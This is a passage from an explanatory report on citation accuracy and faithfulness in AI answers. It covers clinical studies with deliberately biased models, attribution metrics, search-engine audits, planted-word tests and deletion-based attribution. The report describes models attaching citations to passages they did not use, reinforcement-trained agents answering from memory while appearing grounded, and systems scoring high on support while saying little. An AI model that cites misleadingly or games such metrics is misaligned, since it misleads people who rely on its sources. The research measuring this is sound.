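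Published trials of scribes have mostly measured doctors' time, workload and burnout. Nobody seems to have independently tested how often the links lead to the right passage, or whether doctors who have them correct more errors. Researchers could run such a test without much difficulty by planting errors in draft notes and giving only half of the doctors the links.

### Whether explanations rescue clinicians from a bad model

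*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment of this kind for diagnosis. In it, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states reviewed descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

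Each clinician saw two cases without AI and six with a model's predictions. Three of the predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and three from a deliberately biased one. One biased model, for example, predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. A random half of the clinicians also saw an explanation, a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the prediction.

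Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time.

| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Accurate model with heatmap | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The heatmaps recovered only about 2.3 of the 11.3 points that clinicians lost to the biased model, and this gain was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the study does not rule out a useful benefit. But clinicians who saw the heatmaps still did much worse than those who had no AI.

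The heatmaps accurately showed where the models had looked. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes some that highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, which the model could use as a sign of old age. A clinician who wondered why a pneumonia detector was using bone density had good reason to ignore it. But a heatmap shows only a location, so the clinician has to work out what the model detected there and why it mattered. The explanation is partly faithful, though it is very hard to judge whether the evidence supports the model's conclusion.

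The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes another experiment in which heatmaps added little. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent, and adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5 per cent, which was not a significant improvement.

These studies are evidence against the assumption that a clinician who can see the basis of a recommendation will notice when the recommendation is bad, but they do not directly test the fourth criterion of the Cures Act. Software that analyses X-rays or brain scans fails the first criterion, so it is a device whatever it shows the user. A sentence from a guideline is also much easier to assess than a coloured patch on an X-ray.

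### Can a busy clinician review the basis?

The FDA treats software for urgent decisions as failing the fourth criterion, because the user is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation. The agency also cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, which gets worse under time pressure. A tool that chooses between treatments for chronic back pain can therefore stay unregulated, but one for back pain after an accident cannot. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency has not defined "time-critical".

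Most medical decisions are not emergencies, but a doctor with a full waiting room is still short of time. In the survey by Feng and colleagues, doctors took a median of 127 seconds to compare two long answers on five measures, with no patient in front of them. That leaves little time for reading a trial report. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, family doctors in the United States and the Netherlands said they checked AI answers against their own knowledge and gut feeling, or by questioning the model further. Some looked at which sources the model had used, and this gave them a sense of security. A doctor can quickly recognise a reputable journal, but the journal's reputation doesn't show that the source supports the answer. Experiments with the general public suggest that citations can increase trust even when nobody reads them.

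*When fluency outpaces provenance* describes verification as an extra task that comes after the user already has a convenient answer. Designers can make that task smaller. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested made only about three claims per answer, so a doctor could read all the quotations in well under a minute. She would find a claim that needed further checking in about every second answer from GPT-5 mini. Claude Opus 5's answers would each contain nearly two such claims, and she would probably soon stop looking them up.

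A doctor can also save time by checking only the advice that surprises her. This catches absurd errors but misses many plausible ones. Pneumonia is common in people over 80, so if a model suggests it for every patient that age, she will rarely be surprised and will rarely check.

Software could do some of the checking first. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the automatic judge agreed closely with two human annotators on whether quotations supported claims (kappas of 0.86 and 0.81). Language models did much worse at ranking whole answers by quality. Feng and colleagues found that the models' rankings often differed from the doctors', and that GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. It therefore makes sense to limit the software to marking details that the quotation does not support. In the aspirin example, it would highlight "from 12 weeks' gestation", and the doctor would have one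 number to look up.

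## AI search engines: measuring whether a source supports a sentence

Software can flag unsupported details in a medical answer only if its designers have defined what counts as support. Researchers who study AI search engines have developed fairly detailed definitions, because these products attach links to far more sentences than anyone could check by hand.

### What an annotator has to decide

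*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues at Google, 2021) defines a widely used standard called "attributable to identified sources" (AIS). A sentence meets the standard if an ordinary reader would agree with it once "according to this source" is added to the front.

In their main example, a user asks a chatbot for the first solo album by George Harrison of the Beatles and learns that it was *Wonderwall Music*, released in November 1968. The user then asks how old he was at the time, and the chatbot answers, "he was 25 years old". Taken alone, that sentence doesn't say who was 25 or when, so no source can support it. The annotator first has to read it as "George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out". A Wikipedia paragraph with his date of birth (25 February 1943) and the album's release date then supports it, although the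 annotator has to do the subtraction.

The annotators first see the answer and any earlier conversation, but not the source, and say whether they can understand everything in the answer. Rashkin and colleagues found it crucial to hide the source at this stage, since a reader who has it can fill the gaps in a vague sentence without noticing. If the answer is clear enough, the annotators then see the source and decide whether it supports "all of the information" in the answer, so one altered detail is enough for them to say no. Five people judged each example in the study, and the majority view counted.

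Some cases remain debatable. For example, a source might give the running times of *The Fellowship of the Ring*, *The Two Towers* and *The Return of the King* as 178, 179 and 201 minutes. A reader can conclude from this that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes only if they already know that these three films are the trilogy. By design, the standard does not test whether the source is right.

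### Recall and precision, worked by hand

The ALCE benchmark, from *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023), combines AIS-style verdicts on individual pieces of text into two scores for a whole answer. Citation recall is the share of sentences that are fully supported by their citations taken together. Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute to such support.

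Let φ(C, s) be 1 if the passages in C together support sentence s, and 0 otherwise. A sentence s with citations C has a recall of 1 if C is not empty and φ(C, s) = 1. A citation c is irrelevant if it does not support s alone (φ(c, s) = 0) and the other citations together do (φ(C without c, s) = 1). A citation has a precision of 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. The answer's recall is the average over its sentences, and its precision is the average over its citations.

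Here is an invented answer about a town museum, with three sentences and four citations.

| Sentence | What the cited pages contain | Recall of the sentence | Precision of each citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The museum opened in 1921 and has been free since 2001. | A: the opening year. B: the year it became free. | 1 | A: 1, B: 1 |
| It closes on Mondays. | C: the opening hours. D: the café menu. | 1 | C: 1, D: 0 |
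| Children must come with an adult. | No citation | 0 | None |

Recall is 2/3 (67 per cent) and precision is 3/4 (75 per cent). Page A does not support the whole first sentence on its own, but it counts as relevant because page B would not be enough without it. The café menu is irrelevant because the opening hours already provide enough support. If page B were about parking instead, recall would fall to 33 per cent and precision to 25 per cent. Page A would then also score zero, even though it still gives the right year.

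TREC, a series of evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses different rules. It gives a citation one point for full support, half a point for partial support and nothing otherwise. To save money, its judges assess only the first citation in each sentence (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025, *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*). The museum answer would get half a point for A and one point for C. That gives a precision of 1.5/2, again 75 per cent, but a recall of 1.5/3, or 50 per cent instead of 67. Scores from studies with different rules therefore can't be compared directly.

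### Replacing the annotator with a model

Human judges are slow, needing about four minutes for each answer in an early study of search engines. ALCE therefore uses an entailment model, a program trained on pairs of texts with known answers to judge whether the second text follows from the first. Gao and colleagues found that it agreed with people on 85.1 per cent of judgments about recall and 77.6 per cent about precision.

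Most newer audits use a general-purpose language model to judge support, with instructions much like those for a human annotator. Thakur and colleagues tested this on answers that research teams had submitted to TREC. GPT-4o and NIST's human judges each labelled 6,742 pairs of a sentence and a passage as full, partial or no support, and they chose the same label 56 per cent of the time. If both had assigned labels at random in the same proportions, they would have agreed about 34 per cent of the time. GPT-4o was more lenient, finding no support in 18 per cent of pairs, compared with 35 per cent for the human judges.

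On another 14 topics, the human judges saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72 per cent. The increase may only mean that the label swayed them.

A low rate of agreement does not show that the model was at fault. Another person independently rechecked 537 of the pairs on which GPT-4o and the first human had disagreed, and chose GPT-4o's label about half the time and the first human's about a third of the time. Some of the human judges had missed a supporting statement in the middle of a long passage, or had apparently relied on what they already knew. GPT-4o sometimes overlooked the end of a sentence, and it failed to distinguish police from security specialists.

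The model and the human judges ranked the competing systems in much the same order, so automatic scores are more useful for ranking systems than for estimating error rates. For example, *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports that the automatic judge, the open model GPT-OSS 120B, gave higher scores than the human judges did to every system that both assessed.

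The software around the judge can also cause errors. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) withdraws its first version's finding that 17.0 per cent of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models led to no source. The program had lost spaces while reading the PDFs, which made genuine identifiers look invented. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) uses an ordinary parser instead of a language model to match the claims in a research report with their citations, which avoids one possible source of error.

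### Audits from 2023 to 2026

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023), the study that needed four minutes per answer, put 1,450 queries to each of four products: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. On average, citations fully supported 51.5 per cent of the sentences, and 74.5 per cent of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Citations fully supported 68.7 per cent of sentences from Perplexity but 11.1 per cent of those from YouChat, which often gave no citations.

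Liu and colleagues also found that engines with more precise citations gave answers that people rated less useful. The correlation was −0.96, but it rests on only four data points, one per engine. Their explanation is still plausible. Bing Chat often copied from its sources, which made its citations accurate even when the text didn't answer the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, for example, it copied statements about biological evolution.

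By 2025, several companies offered "deep research" modes, in which a model searches repeatedly and writes a long report. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put 303 questions to nine search and research products. For each answer, they made two grids with a row for every statement and a column for every source. One recorded which sources the answer cited for each statement, and the other recorded which sources a language model judged to support it. Comparing the grids shows how many citations are accurate and how many statements have no support from any listed source, cited or not. These are some of the results from August 2025, in per cent.

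| Product | Relevant statements without support from any listed source | Accurate citations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, deep research | 12.5 | 79.1 |
| GPT-5, web search | 58.9 | 31.4 |
| YouChat, deep research | 74.6 | 72.3 |
| Copilot, Think Deeper | 90.2 | 62.1 |
| Perplexity, deep research | 97.5 | 58.0 |

The products have changed since then, and the figures were already rough. The model's verdicts correlated with people's at 0.62 in a check of 100 judgments. The Perplexity figures are also hard to reconcile. Its reports averaged 30 statements, about seven of them relevant, and six citations, three or four of them accurate. If 97.5 per cent of the relevant statements had no support, almost all of the accurate citations must have been attached to irrelevant ones. For Gemini, the paper gives citation accuracy as 50.3 per cent in one place and 40.3 per cent in another. The wide gap between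 GPT-5's deep research mode and the other products is more credible than any single figure.

Google places summaries called AI Overviews above its search results. They reach 2.5 billion people a month, who rarely check the sources, according to *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026). In the largest recent audit, *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and collected 7,583 overviews. They used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, to split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each claim with the text of all the pages its overview cited.

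The pages supported 89.0 per cent of the claims, including 4.4 per cent that they supported only in vaguer terms. They did not mention 7.0 per cent, contradicted 2.7 per cent, and contradicted one another on the other 1.4 per cent. One overview, for instance, described Artemis II as a crewed mission that orbits the Moon, but according to its source, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

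The figure of 11.0 per cent for claims without proper support is probably too high in some respects. The researchers could not read social media pages, and if those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3 per cent. Weather forecasts also changed before the program fetched the page, so correct temperatures looked like errors. But the test was lenient in other respects, because a claim passed if any page cited in the overview supported it, as in SourceCheckup. The median overview cited eight pages, so a reader might have to open all eight to find the right one.

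The products have probably improved, but the support figures for 2023 (51.5 per cent) and 2026 (89.0 per cent) are not directly comparable. The first is for whole sentences and the second is for single claims. If each claim has an 89 per cent chance of support, independently of the others, a sentence with three claims has only a 70 per cent chance of full support.

Results for research agents vary just as much with the test. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78 per cent for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94 per cent for Claude with search. On another, which used real requests from Perplexity's users, the best system scored 65 per cent for citation quality. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,863 citations by agents working on biomedical questions. Only about 0.7 per cent were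 invented, but 15.9 per cent of the real ones did not support the claim. As with the legal research tools, a program that checked only whether the sources exist would have missed most of the faulty citations.

### How a good score can hide a bad answer

Recall gives every sentence the same weight. Liu and colleagues thought that systems should cite a source even for "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may be news to another. That standard is reasonable for each sentence, but it lets trivial sentences dominate the average. Suppose a tenant asks whether her landlord can keep part of her deposit because the paint has faded, and the answer has ten sentences. Nine are about what a deposit is and how landlords usually hold it, and each has a sound citation. The tenth, which says that the landlord can't charge for faded paint, has none. Recall is 90 per cent and precision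 is 100 per cent, yet she has no source to show the landlord for the claim she needs. Ten more well-cited sentences about deposits would raise recall to 95 per cent without giving her that source.

A system can also get high citation scores by attempting very little. When Gao and colleagues used the first passage the search found as the whole answer and cited that passage, the citation scores were almost perfect. ALCE penalises this only because it scores fluency and correctness separately.

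Something similar happened in the 2025 TREC evaluation. Upadhyay and colleagues report human scores for support and for completeness, the share of essential facts that an answer fully stated. The table shows the scores for five of the systems, in per cent.

| System | Support, human judges | Support, GPT-OSS 120B | Essential facts stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| no-llm-refined | 84 | 95 | 6 |
| IDACCS-hybrid-gpt4-1 | 79 | 87 | 19 |
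| LAS-agentic-RAG-agent | 37 | 58 | 37 |
| Kun-Third | 36 | 50 | 39 |
| uema2lab_base | 7 | 12 | 27 |

The system with the best support was the least complete of the 20 whose completeness people assessed in full, and the most complete one, Kun-Third, had fairly poor support. The last row shows that a system can have poor support and still give incomplete answers. TREC's judges looked only at the first citation, which may have been unfair to systems that combined several sources in one sentence. Even so, a developer who tuned a product for support alone could easily end up with a system like the one in the first row.

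Support scores also don't measure whether the source is credible. An answer that accurately quotes a seller on the benefits of its own vitamin pills gets a perfect score. Xu and colleagues therefore rated the credibility of the cited websites separately, on a scale from 0 to 1. The sites cited by AI Overviews averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for all the ordinary results on the first page. But they scored slightly lower than the top three ordinary links, which people are most likely to open. The credibility of the sources was largely unrelated to how well they supported the claims.

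Finally, an answer can cite good sources, with every statement fully supported, and still leave out the sources that disagree. *DeepTRACE* included 168 questions on matters of public debate, such as why alternative energy cannot effectively replace fossil fuels. An answer counted as one-sided unless it included points both for and against. By this test, 55 per cent of the answers from GPT-5's deep research mode and 95 per cent of those from Copilot were one-sided. These rates do not measure error, because the wording of such a question invites a one-sided answer and some debates have a right side.

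*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that research agents should show contradictions in the evidence instead of smoothing them over. This is difficult to audit because an overview may omit contrary pages. Xu and colleagues could detect conflicts among the pages that an overview cited, but they would have had to run their own searches to find contrary pages that it left out.

### What the formula leaves out

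All of these scores depend on φ(C, s), which takes only the sources and the sentence as inputs, so they measure support but not faithfulness.

Gao and colleagues tested a system that post-rationalizes by design. ChatGPT answered questions from memory, and a separate search program then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence. On one set of factual questions, the answers contained 38.3 per cent of the correct facts, compared with 40.4 per cent when ChatGPT had five passages to read. But citation recall was only 26.7 per cent, compared with 73.6 per cent with the passages, because the search program often picked a passage that did not fit the sentence. A better search program could raise citation recall towards 100 per cent, even though the passages would still have played no part in producing the answers.

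## Planted words: citations to passages the model did not use

To find out whether a model used the passage it cites, researchers have to alter the passages and see how the citations change. In December 2024, Wallat and colleagues described a simple test. They copied a few words of a model's answer into a passage that did not contain the answer, asked the question again, and checked whether the model now cited that passage.

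The test is based on the idea that if citations are faithful, adding irrelevant material to the input should not change which sources the model cites, as long as the answer stays the same.

### How the planting test works

The researchers tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them. They used 1,444 real user questions and gave the model the five Wikipedia passages ranked most relevant to each. The model predicted which passages were relevant and which ones it would cite, then wrote an answer without citations, and finally wrote the answer again with them. Cohere describes a similar order for the related model Command R, which generates an answer and then inserts the citations.

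One question was who played Apollo Creed in the film *Rocky*. Command R+ answered "Carl Weathers" and cited two passages. The researchers then took an unrelated passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address and added the actor's name to the end, so its last words were "we also meet at a time when that Carl Weathers". When they asked again with this passage included, the model gave the same answer and cited the Nixon passage along with the original two.

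The researchers planted words in three kinds of passage. Some were random passages that had come up in searches for other questions. The others were already among the five, and the model had either judged them relevant without citing them or cited them for a different statement. The original statement reappeared in only 63 to 70 per cent of the new answers. The researchers discarded the rest because they had no matching statement whose citations could be compared. The counts are in the published version, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025).

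| Passage with the planted words | Attempts | Statement reappeared | Planted passage cited | Share of reappearances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% |
| Relevant but not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% |
| Cited for another statement | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% |

Command R+ cited passages with planted words much less often when the passages were random than when they were about the right subject, which suggests that it does more than match words.

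### What the 57 per cent measures

The preprint's abstract generalised the highest of these results into a claim that up to 57 per cent of citations lack faithfulness. Others have repeated this claim. For example, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) applies the figure to citations "in current attributed RAG systems". The published paper makes the same claim in its abstract, but its conclusion describes the result more accurately, as up to 57 per cent "of such insertions".

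The 57 per cent is a share of 476 doctored passages, so it is not an estimate of how many of the citations Command R+ gives in ordinary use are unfaithful. If 57 per cent of an employer's staff click on the link in a fake phishing email, the test shows that they are easy to fool, but not how many of the emails they normally open are fraudulent. Abbas and colleagues similarly point out that the researchers designed this condition to provoke the behaviour, not to estimate how common it is.

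The figure also leaves out the discarded answers. If we count all 702 attempts and treat the discarded ones as not citing the planted passage, the share falls to 39 per cent. A planted passage also counted as cited even if the model kept its original citations, as it did for Carl Weathers. A reader checking that answer would have found one absurd source and two that the model had cited before anyone tampered with the input. The test gives no reason to think those two were unfaithful.

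It is still a poor result for a model that Cohere built to cite documents. Readers expect a cited passage to contain the information, but a stray name at the end of a passage was often enough to make the model cite it.

### A repeat with a control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. They told it to answer only from five numbered passages and to end each sentence with exactly one citation, so it could cite a planted passage only by dropping the original citation.

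In their main example, the researchers asked the model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It correctly answered Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, from an article about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to passage 4, a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited passage 4, although passage 1 was still there.

Their main improvement was a control. A model might have cited the doctored passage even without the planted words, so they subtracted the rate at which this happened:

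attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

For relevant passages that the model had not cited, the second term is zero by design. Removing the planted words restores the original input exactly, and the researchers had set the model to give the same output for the same input, so it again does not cite the passage for the statement. For random passages, they had to measure the term. Models cited the foreign passage without the planted words in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

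The control made a great difference for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. On a loose count, which accepted a citation to the planted passage anywhere in the new answer, the model cited these passages 79 to 90 per cent of the time. But the researchers had chosen them precisely because the model already cited them, so without any planting the rate was 100 per cent. On one set of questions, the model cited 58 of 69 such passages after planting and all 69 before it, which gives an attributable rate of −15.9 percentage points. The impressive raw rate came entirely from the sampling rule. When the researchers counted only citations attached to the matching sentence, the attributable rate was between 10.6 and 19.7 points. (The 55 per cent that Wallat and colleagues found for such passages does not have this fault, because they too counted only citations for the planted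 statement.)

For relevant but uncited passages, the citation moved to the planted words in 14.0 per cent of cases on Natural Questions, the question set from the original study. The rate was 9.1 per cent on QAMPARI and 14.8 per cent on HAGRID, which also use Wikipedia, and 2.9 per cent on RAGTruth, which uses other web pages and tends to produce longer answers. Khan and Bhuyan could not tell which of these differences explains the low rate on RAGTruth. Because the rate varies this much between datasets, a single figure for a model can be misleading.

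The missing control does not explain the drop from 57 to 14 per cent, since the control figure for this kind of passage is zero. The models and the citation rules both differ, as Command R+ could add the planted passage to its existing citations, whereas Qwen had to give one up. Khan and Bhuyan also scored answers whether or not the planted words reappeared in them. They did so because the same four words appeared in 60 to 74 per cent of answers even when nobody had planted anything, so their presence is little evidence that planting had an effect.

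The new figures can be misread in the same way as the old one. On the Wikipedia questions, about one citation in seven moved when someone planted words to attract it, and on QAMPARI it was closer to one in eleven. The paper's abstract describes the first figure as the share of citations that are unfaithful. But most documents a model reads have not had its own phrases planted in them, although relevant passages often share some wording with the answer anyway.

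### Agents rewarded for correct answers

Developers increasingly train search agents with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many questions, a program compares its final answers with the correct ones, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the successful attempts. A model that gives the right answer but cites the wrong passage still gets the full reward. Citations might still improve along with answers, for instance if the model learns to read its sources more carefully.

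Khan and Bhuyan tested three agents that other researchers had trained in this way from the same Qwen model, so any difference between an agent and the original model must come from the extra training. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model's citation moved to a relevant passage with planted words.

| Question set | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
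| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

None of the agents cited more faithfully than the original model by a statistically significant margin. The only significant difference was on RAGTruth, where R-Search did 3.0 points worse.

This is good evidence against a large improvement, but the study could reliably detect only shifts of about seven points, which is half of the original rate on Natural Questions. For Search-R1 on those questions, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of 6.9 points to a rise of 4.2. The training might therefore have cut the rate by a third without the study detecting it. All four models have about 7 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the far larger models in commercial products.

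The agents also could not run their own searches, as they had learned to do. The researchers gave every model the same five passages so that differences in searching would not affect the comparison. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 52 per cent of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37 per cent for the original model, perhaps because Search-R1 would normally have searched again. If it skipped the questions whose answers were hardest to cite, its rate looks better than it should.

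Two other studies let agents search for themselves. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents*, applied the Search-R1 training method to a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. Accuracy rose on all seven question sets. But the share of correct answers that appeared somewhere in the text the agent had found fell from 84.0 to 42.9 per cent on one set, Bamboogle, and from 88.3 to 71.8 per cent on another, MuSiQue. The agent was apparently giving more answers from memory.

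Liu and colleagues blame the reward, which gives a lucky guess from memory as much credit as an answer the agent looked up. It also penalises a good search if the agent then misreads what it found. But the average share across all seven sets rose only from 75.0 to 76.9 per cent, so the training did not make agents abandon evidence in general. Bamboogle also has only 125 questions. On that set, though, the proportion of the agent's searches that found the correct answer fell from 35.2 to 19.2 per cent after training, so the lower share was not just a side effect of answering more questions correctly.

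The study did not look at citations. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) did, but it only counted them. After training that rewarded only correct answers, a larger agent cited fewer web pages than before on hard web-search questions that all the compared agents had solved. Such training may therefore reduce how much evidence an agent gathers or shows, and there is no sign that it teaches the agent to cite the right passage. Developers who want faithful citations will probably have to reward them directly.

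### Tracing a citation inside a model

The planting test examines only the model's inputs and outputs. Van Dort and Heuss looked at the internal computations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that it cites partly by matching names between the question and the document. They used activation patching, which copies activations between a run with a relevant document and a run with an irrelevant one. Activations are the numbers that a model computes for each word at each of its layers.

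In the Uganda example, the relevant document stated that Kampala is the capital, and the prompt supplied the start of the answer, "The capital of Uganda is". The researchers then measured how strongly the model preferred to follow its answer with an opening bracket, which would begin a citation, and not a full stop. If R is this preference with the relevant document, I is the preference with the irrelevant one, and P is the preference after copying, the effect of the copied part is

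score = (P − I) / (R − I)

Suppose the preference is 4 with the relevant document and −2 with the irrelevant one. If copying one component into the second run raises the preference to 1, the score is 3/6, which means the component restores half of the difference.

No single component controlled the citations. Corrupting one component removed more than 60 per cent of the citing behaviour, but copying a healthy component into the other run typically restored only 10 to 30 per cent. The model seems to cite a passage only if several internal checks pass, and one of the early checks is whether the names match.

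The researchers also changed how often the model cited passages by adjusting the relevant components. When they strengthened these by a fifth, the model added a citation in more than 90 per cent of the cases where it had wrongly left one out, and its answers hardly changed. Weakening them removed 9 of 13 unjustified citations. Since citing can change this much with little effect on the answers, citing and answering must be at least partly separate processes.

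The setting was very narrow. Each prompt had one short document, and the researchers traced the components only on questions with the same sentence structure, where the model clearly favoured a citation in one run and not in the other. Strengthening the same components helped much less with harder questions that needed several documents, raising the share of cases in which the model cited exactly the right set from 0.1 to 2.4 per cent. Van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produces the answer itself, so they could not establish whether "Kampala" came from the document or from the model's training.

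### Whether a moved citation proves that the answer came from memory

Wallat and colleagues treat a citation to planted words as a sign of post-rationalization, and so of an answer from memory. But a model could also cite the passage with the planted words if it had read the answer in the right passage and then chose its citation carelessly. Similarly, if a student writes an essay from her reading and then adds footnotes by searching her books for matching phrases, some footnotes may point to the wrong book even though the essay came from her reading.

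A careless citation is the less serious fault for somebody contesting a decision, such as the home-care client, because correcting the document the system did read could still reverse the decision.

An additional check by Wallat and colleagues gives some evidence that the model was not answering from memory. They took the 273 cases in which Command R+ had cited a relevant passage with planted words, and asked the question again with only that passage. The model repeated its original statement in 57 cases. If it had been answering from memory regardless of the documents, it should have repeated the statement much more often. But it did so in only 111 cases when given all the passages it had originally cited, so its answers were unstable even with those passages. Its training to rely on documents may also have stopped it from answering from memory.

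Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the doctored passage really does contain the words of the claim, so a model told to answer from the passages could be following its instructions when it cites that passage. The Ledger example may be such a case. The episode summary is about the Joker, and adding "Heath Ledger plays the" at the end brings it close to stating the answer, although it never mentions the film. Nixon's speech gives no such support to the claim about Carl Weathers. The researchers did not check by hand how many of their cases resembled each example.

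A better test for memory is to change the fact itself, as Abbas and colleagues did with dates. With the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, 8.2 per cent of the claims they could classify kept the original date, and only 4.6 per cent did when the false date was within five years of the true one. The model therefore took most of these claims from the passages. The question sets and prompts were different, so these rates can't be subtracted from the 14.0 per cent that moved to planted words. But a model can evidently rely on its passages for most answers and still produce citations that planted words easily redirect.

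Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by running both tests on the same answer. In the Ledger example, they would replace Ledger's name with another actor's throughout the original passages and plant four words of the model's new answer in the episode summary.

| | Citation stays with the original passage | Citation moves to the planted words |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer changes to the new actor** | The model read the passage and cited it | The model read the passage but cited carelessly |
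| **Answer is still Heath Ledger** | The model answered from memory and cited a passage that contradicts it | The model answered from memory and matched words to find a source |

None of these studies ran both tests on the same answers. Until a study does, a moved citation is good evidence that the citing step is shallow, but weak evidence about where the answer came from.

Wallat and colleagues suggest that a model answering from memory should leave out the citation or list "model memory" as the source. The largest model that Abbas and colleagues tested sometimes did something similar without being told to. About a quarter of its answers gave the altered date from the passages, along with the date from the model's memory and a note that the source looked wrong. In one case, the passages put the last season of the television series *Jersey Shore* in 2029, and the answer included a warning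 that this could be an error. Such notes are useful to an overseer, but the model can write them only when the passages conflict with its memory.

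## Deleting sources to find which one changed the answer

An auditor can test which document produced an answer without using the model's citations. In this deletion test, the auditor removes a source, keeps everything else the same and measures how the answer changes. The planting test instead adds words and checks the citation.

### Scoring one deletion

Suppose a housing agency has a language model read an applicant's file and write an assessment, which includes the sentence "The applicant's income is over the limit". The auditor doesn't need a new assessment for each deletion. A language model computes a probability for every possible next word, so software can run the original sentence through it and multiply the probabilities of the words. It does this once with the full file and once without the payslip:

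drop for source i = log P(statement | all sources) − log P(statement | all sources except i)

Researchers call the drop in a statement's log probability when a source is deleted the source's leave-one-out score. A score of zero means deleting the source made no difference to the statement's probability. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.7 means the deletion about halved it.

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) proposed two related scores in *ERASER* for a whole set of cited passages. Let m(x) be the probability of the model's original decision given the full input x, and let r be the cited part.

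comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Comprehensiveness measures whether the cited passages were necessary, so a high score is good. A low sufficiency score is good because it means the cited passages alone would have led to nearly the same decision.

*ERASER* collects seven datasets in which people marked the text that supports each answer. One consists of film reviews, which a model classified as positive or negative. The researchers ranked the words in each review by the model's attention weights, which control how much it draws on each word, and also by LIME. The attention ranking agreed better with the words people had marked, scoring 0.417 out of 1, compared with 0.280 for LIME and 0.259 for a random ranking. But deleting LIME's top words lowered the probability the model gave its original answer by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.129 for attention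 and 0.058 for random words. The words people marked as evidence were not always the ones that most affected the model's answer.

### Two documents that show the same thing

Deleting one source at a time fails when sources are redundant, like the payslip (A) and the tax return (B) that each show that the housing applicant's income is over the limit. Suppose the file also holds a doctor's letter (C) that does not mention income, and the statement has a probability of 95 per cent if the model's input includes A or B, and 5 per cent if it includes neither.

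Deleting any one document leaves the probability at 95 per cent, so all three leave-one-out scores are zero and the payslip looks as irrelevant as the doctor's letter. The *ERASER* scores are more useful if somebody already knows which set of documents to test. Citing only the payslip gives 0 on both, which correctly shows that it was enough but not necessary. Citing the payslip and the tax return gives a comprehensiveness of 0.90 and a sufficiency of 0. Citing the entire file gives the same result, so the scores are of little use without a limit on how much a system may cite.

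Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, look for the right set by deleting many sources at once. Their method has five steps:

1. Split the documents into sources, usually sentences.
2. Draw random subsets, keeping each source with a probability of one half.
3. For each subset, compute the probability p of the original statement and convert it to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). Probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1, but log-odds can take any value, which makes them easier to predict with a sum.
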